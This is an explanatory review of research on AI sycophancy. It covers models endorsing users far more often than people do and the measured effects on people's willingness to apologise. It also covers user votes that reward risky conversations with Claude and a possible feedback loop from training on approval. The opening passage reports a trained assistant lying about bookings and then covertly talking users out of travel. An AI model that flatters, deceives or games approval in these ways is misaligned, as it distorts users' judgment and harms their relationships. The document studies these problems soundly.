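Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did raise scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often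 showed little change after training on user feedback, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

No real people took part, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. Real users' susceptibility may also be harder to detect from a conversation than from a written background. But an assistant that remembers past conversations may have a lot of information about its user. It usually has none about the paid rater who will judge an answer, so a model trained on raters' approval can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

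### How agreement changes people's judgment

Assistants can agree with people often even without extreme training. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on three sets of prompts and used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
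|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | Not reported | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, or 50% in the 2025 preprint. These figures seem to be percentage points, because the paper gives its results for general advice as differences from people's 39%, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from people's 0% for the Reddit posts. The 87% in the table is people's 39% plus the reported gap of 48 points. People's rate for the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the community had blamed the writer.

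The percentages also leave out answers that took no clear side. On general requests for advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only about 885 of 3,027 answers, and most of those verdicts endorsed the person.

Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where other users had blamed the person who posted it. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table compares people who received agreement with those who received criticism.

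| Measure | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Of the people who received agreeable replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of those who received critical replies. Yet people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to ask it for advice again. Some described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair". Training a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

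A warning label would probably not help much. When the researchers told people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person, people trusted the reply less, but it influenced their judgment just as strongly. Replies in a neutral, machine-like style were as influential as warm ones.

The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody checked who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to become more certain. The study also had no neutral AI, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which made a neutral condition hard to create.

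### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

A later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral assistant. After this assistant wrote an answer, a language model then edited it to remove praise and agreement. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose problems where agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse someone help.

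People with the agreeable assistant became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral assistant, on a scale of one to seven. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Their lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing the assistant with the people around them, since they felt nearly as well understood by the assistant.

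These effects are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they grow. They matter mainly because so many people use such assistants. Another experiment, with 1,099 people, compared a single conversation with an agreeable AI to one with a neutral AI. People who talked to the agreeable AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or try less to see that person's side. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' study came from the critical replies, though the two studies did not measure exactly the same things.

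Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The agreeable assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it were more likely than other participants to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

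Nearly half of the participants therefore wanted something else, and training could easily override their preferences. Suppose the remaining choices split evenly between the other two assistants. The agreeable style then has a reward about 0.88 higher than each of the others. If the starting model used all three styles equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would use one of the other two styles in about one of every 3,200 conversations.

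### How users rate conversations that may harm them

User votes on real conversations fit this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where it risked giving users a false picture of reality, replacing their moral judgment with its own, or taking over decisions that should reflect their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote every message to a user's romantic partner, and the user apparently sent them unchanged.

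Each kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have 50,000 that involve severe risk.

Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had voted on. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk and in every subject area.

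The pattern changed when a conversation showed signs that harm had already happened. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some wrote "It wasn't me". Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Hindsight feedback would therefore pick up the regretted messages but could miss the false beliefs, unless someone showed users that the beliefs were false.

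The votes cannot show that people liked these conversations because of the risky behaviour. Each vote covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who hand many decisions to Claude may also vote more generously in general.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reinforce such behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited it, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model to pick the best from larger and larger groups of answers. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking by its scores didn't change the share of risky answers much, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them as users did.

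### Whether the loop closes

Cheng and colleagues warn that these effects could reinforce each other. The full loop would work like this:

1. An assistant agrees with users more than other people would.
2. Users give the agreeable answers better ratings.
3. The developer trains on those ratings, and the next model agrees more.
4. Users trust the new model more and bring it more of their personal problems.
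5. Their ratings train the model after that, and the process repeats.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. Several experiments with different participants found that people rate agreement highly or choose it, and the votes on Claude are consistent with this. But the agreement rates come from models available in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The simulations show that the third step can happen, and the GPT-4o update probably shows that it did. Meta's experiment is the only one here that changed the weight on real users' approval and nothing else. Its model became more cheerful, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether it agreed more with users who were wrong.

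The evidence for the fourth step is mostly what people said they would do. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to return, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked where people would turn for advice. Neither measured how much people used an assistant when they were free to ignore it. For the fifth step, only the simulations ran through several rounds of training and feedback. OpenAI's staff stopped the process with GPT-4o after a few days.

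Users who dislike flattery could also slow the loop by voting against it, but they might speed it up by leaving. Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users like agreement and 400 dislike it, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second stop using the assistant. Of the 820 who remain, 66% like agreement, up from 60%, so the next round of votes favours it more strongly. The developer would see a warning in the falling number of users but not in the ratings.

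### People who notice flattery and people who want it

Some users who notice that a model is flattering them stop using it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Users tested whether ChatGPT was flattering them by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, or by giving the same prompt to another company's model. Some then told it to challenge them, skipped the compliments, or switched to a competitor. One person lost all motivation for a project after realising that ChatGPT's praise for it meant nothing.

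Others valued the affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, and some said it had helped them through a crisis. By a rough word count, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed concern about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive feelings towards it or related behaviour. These figures don't measure how common either view is among ChatGPT's users, because the researchers searched for words related to flattery and forum users are not typical.

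This disagreement supports an objection to much of the research. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies measured how people perceive it. Researchers typically check whether a model changes its answer when a prompt mentions the user's opinion or asks "Are you sure?". Batzner and colleagues recommend describing such results with a more modest term, like "agreeableness bias", because a model may also adapt to a person for good reasons.

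The objection applies to Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models, in which a language model judged the answers. It applies much less to their experiments and the three-week study, which recorded people's reactions. Asking whether people perceive flattery is also an incomplete test, because flattery influenced participants who didn't perceive it and called an agreeable AI "objective."

### When approval is still a good guide

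User approval is useful despite these problems. OpenAI still values votes because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, and that users gave some hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. A developer who ignored users entirely would lose these signals and might not notice that an assistant had become slow, rude or unhelpful.

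Approval is most misleading when people have a stake in the answer and can't check it, as in a quarrel with a partner. A developer could give votes less weight in those conversations, but Meta's heart reactions were concentrated in the emotional conversations where they are least reliable.

Letting users choose a personality, as OpenAI promised, would help those who want criticism. But most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose agreement when they had the choice, so the researchers expect that developers will also have to change the models themselves. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional mode that developers would train on later results, such as less regret or progress towards a goal. Users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it.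 Users who ask for a challenge may still press thumbs-down when they get one, so developers would have to avoid treating that vote as proof of a bad answer.
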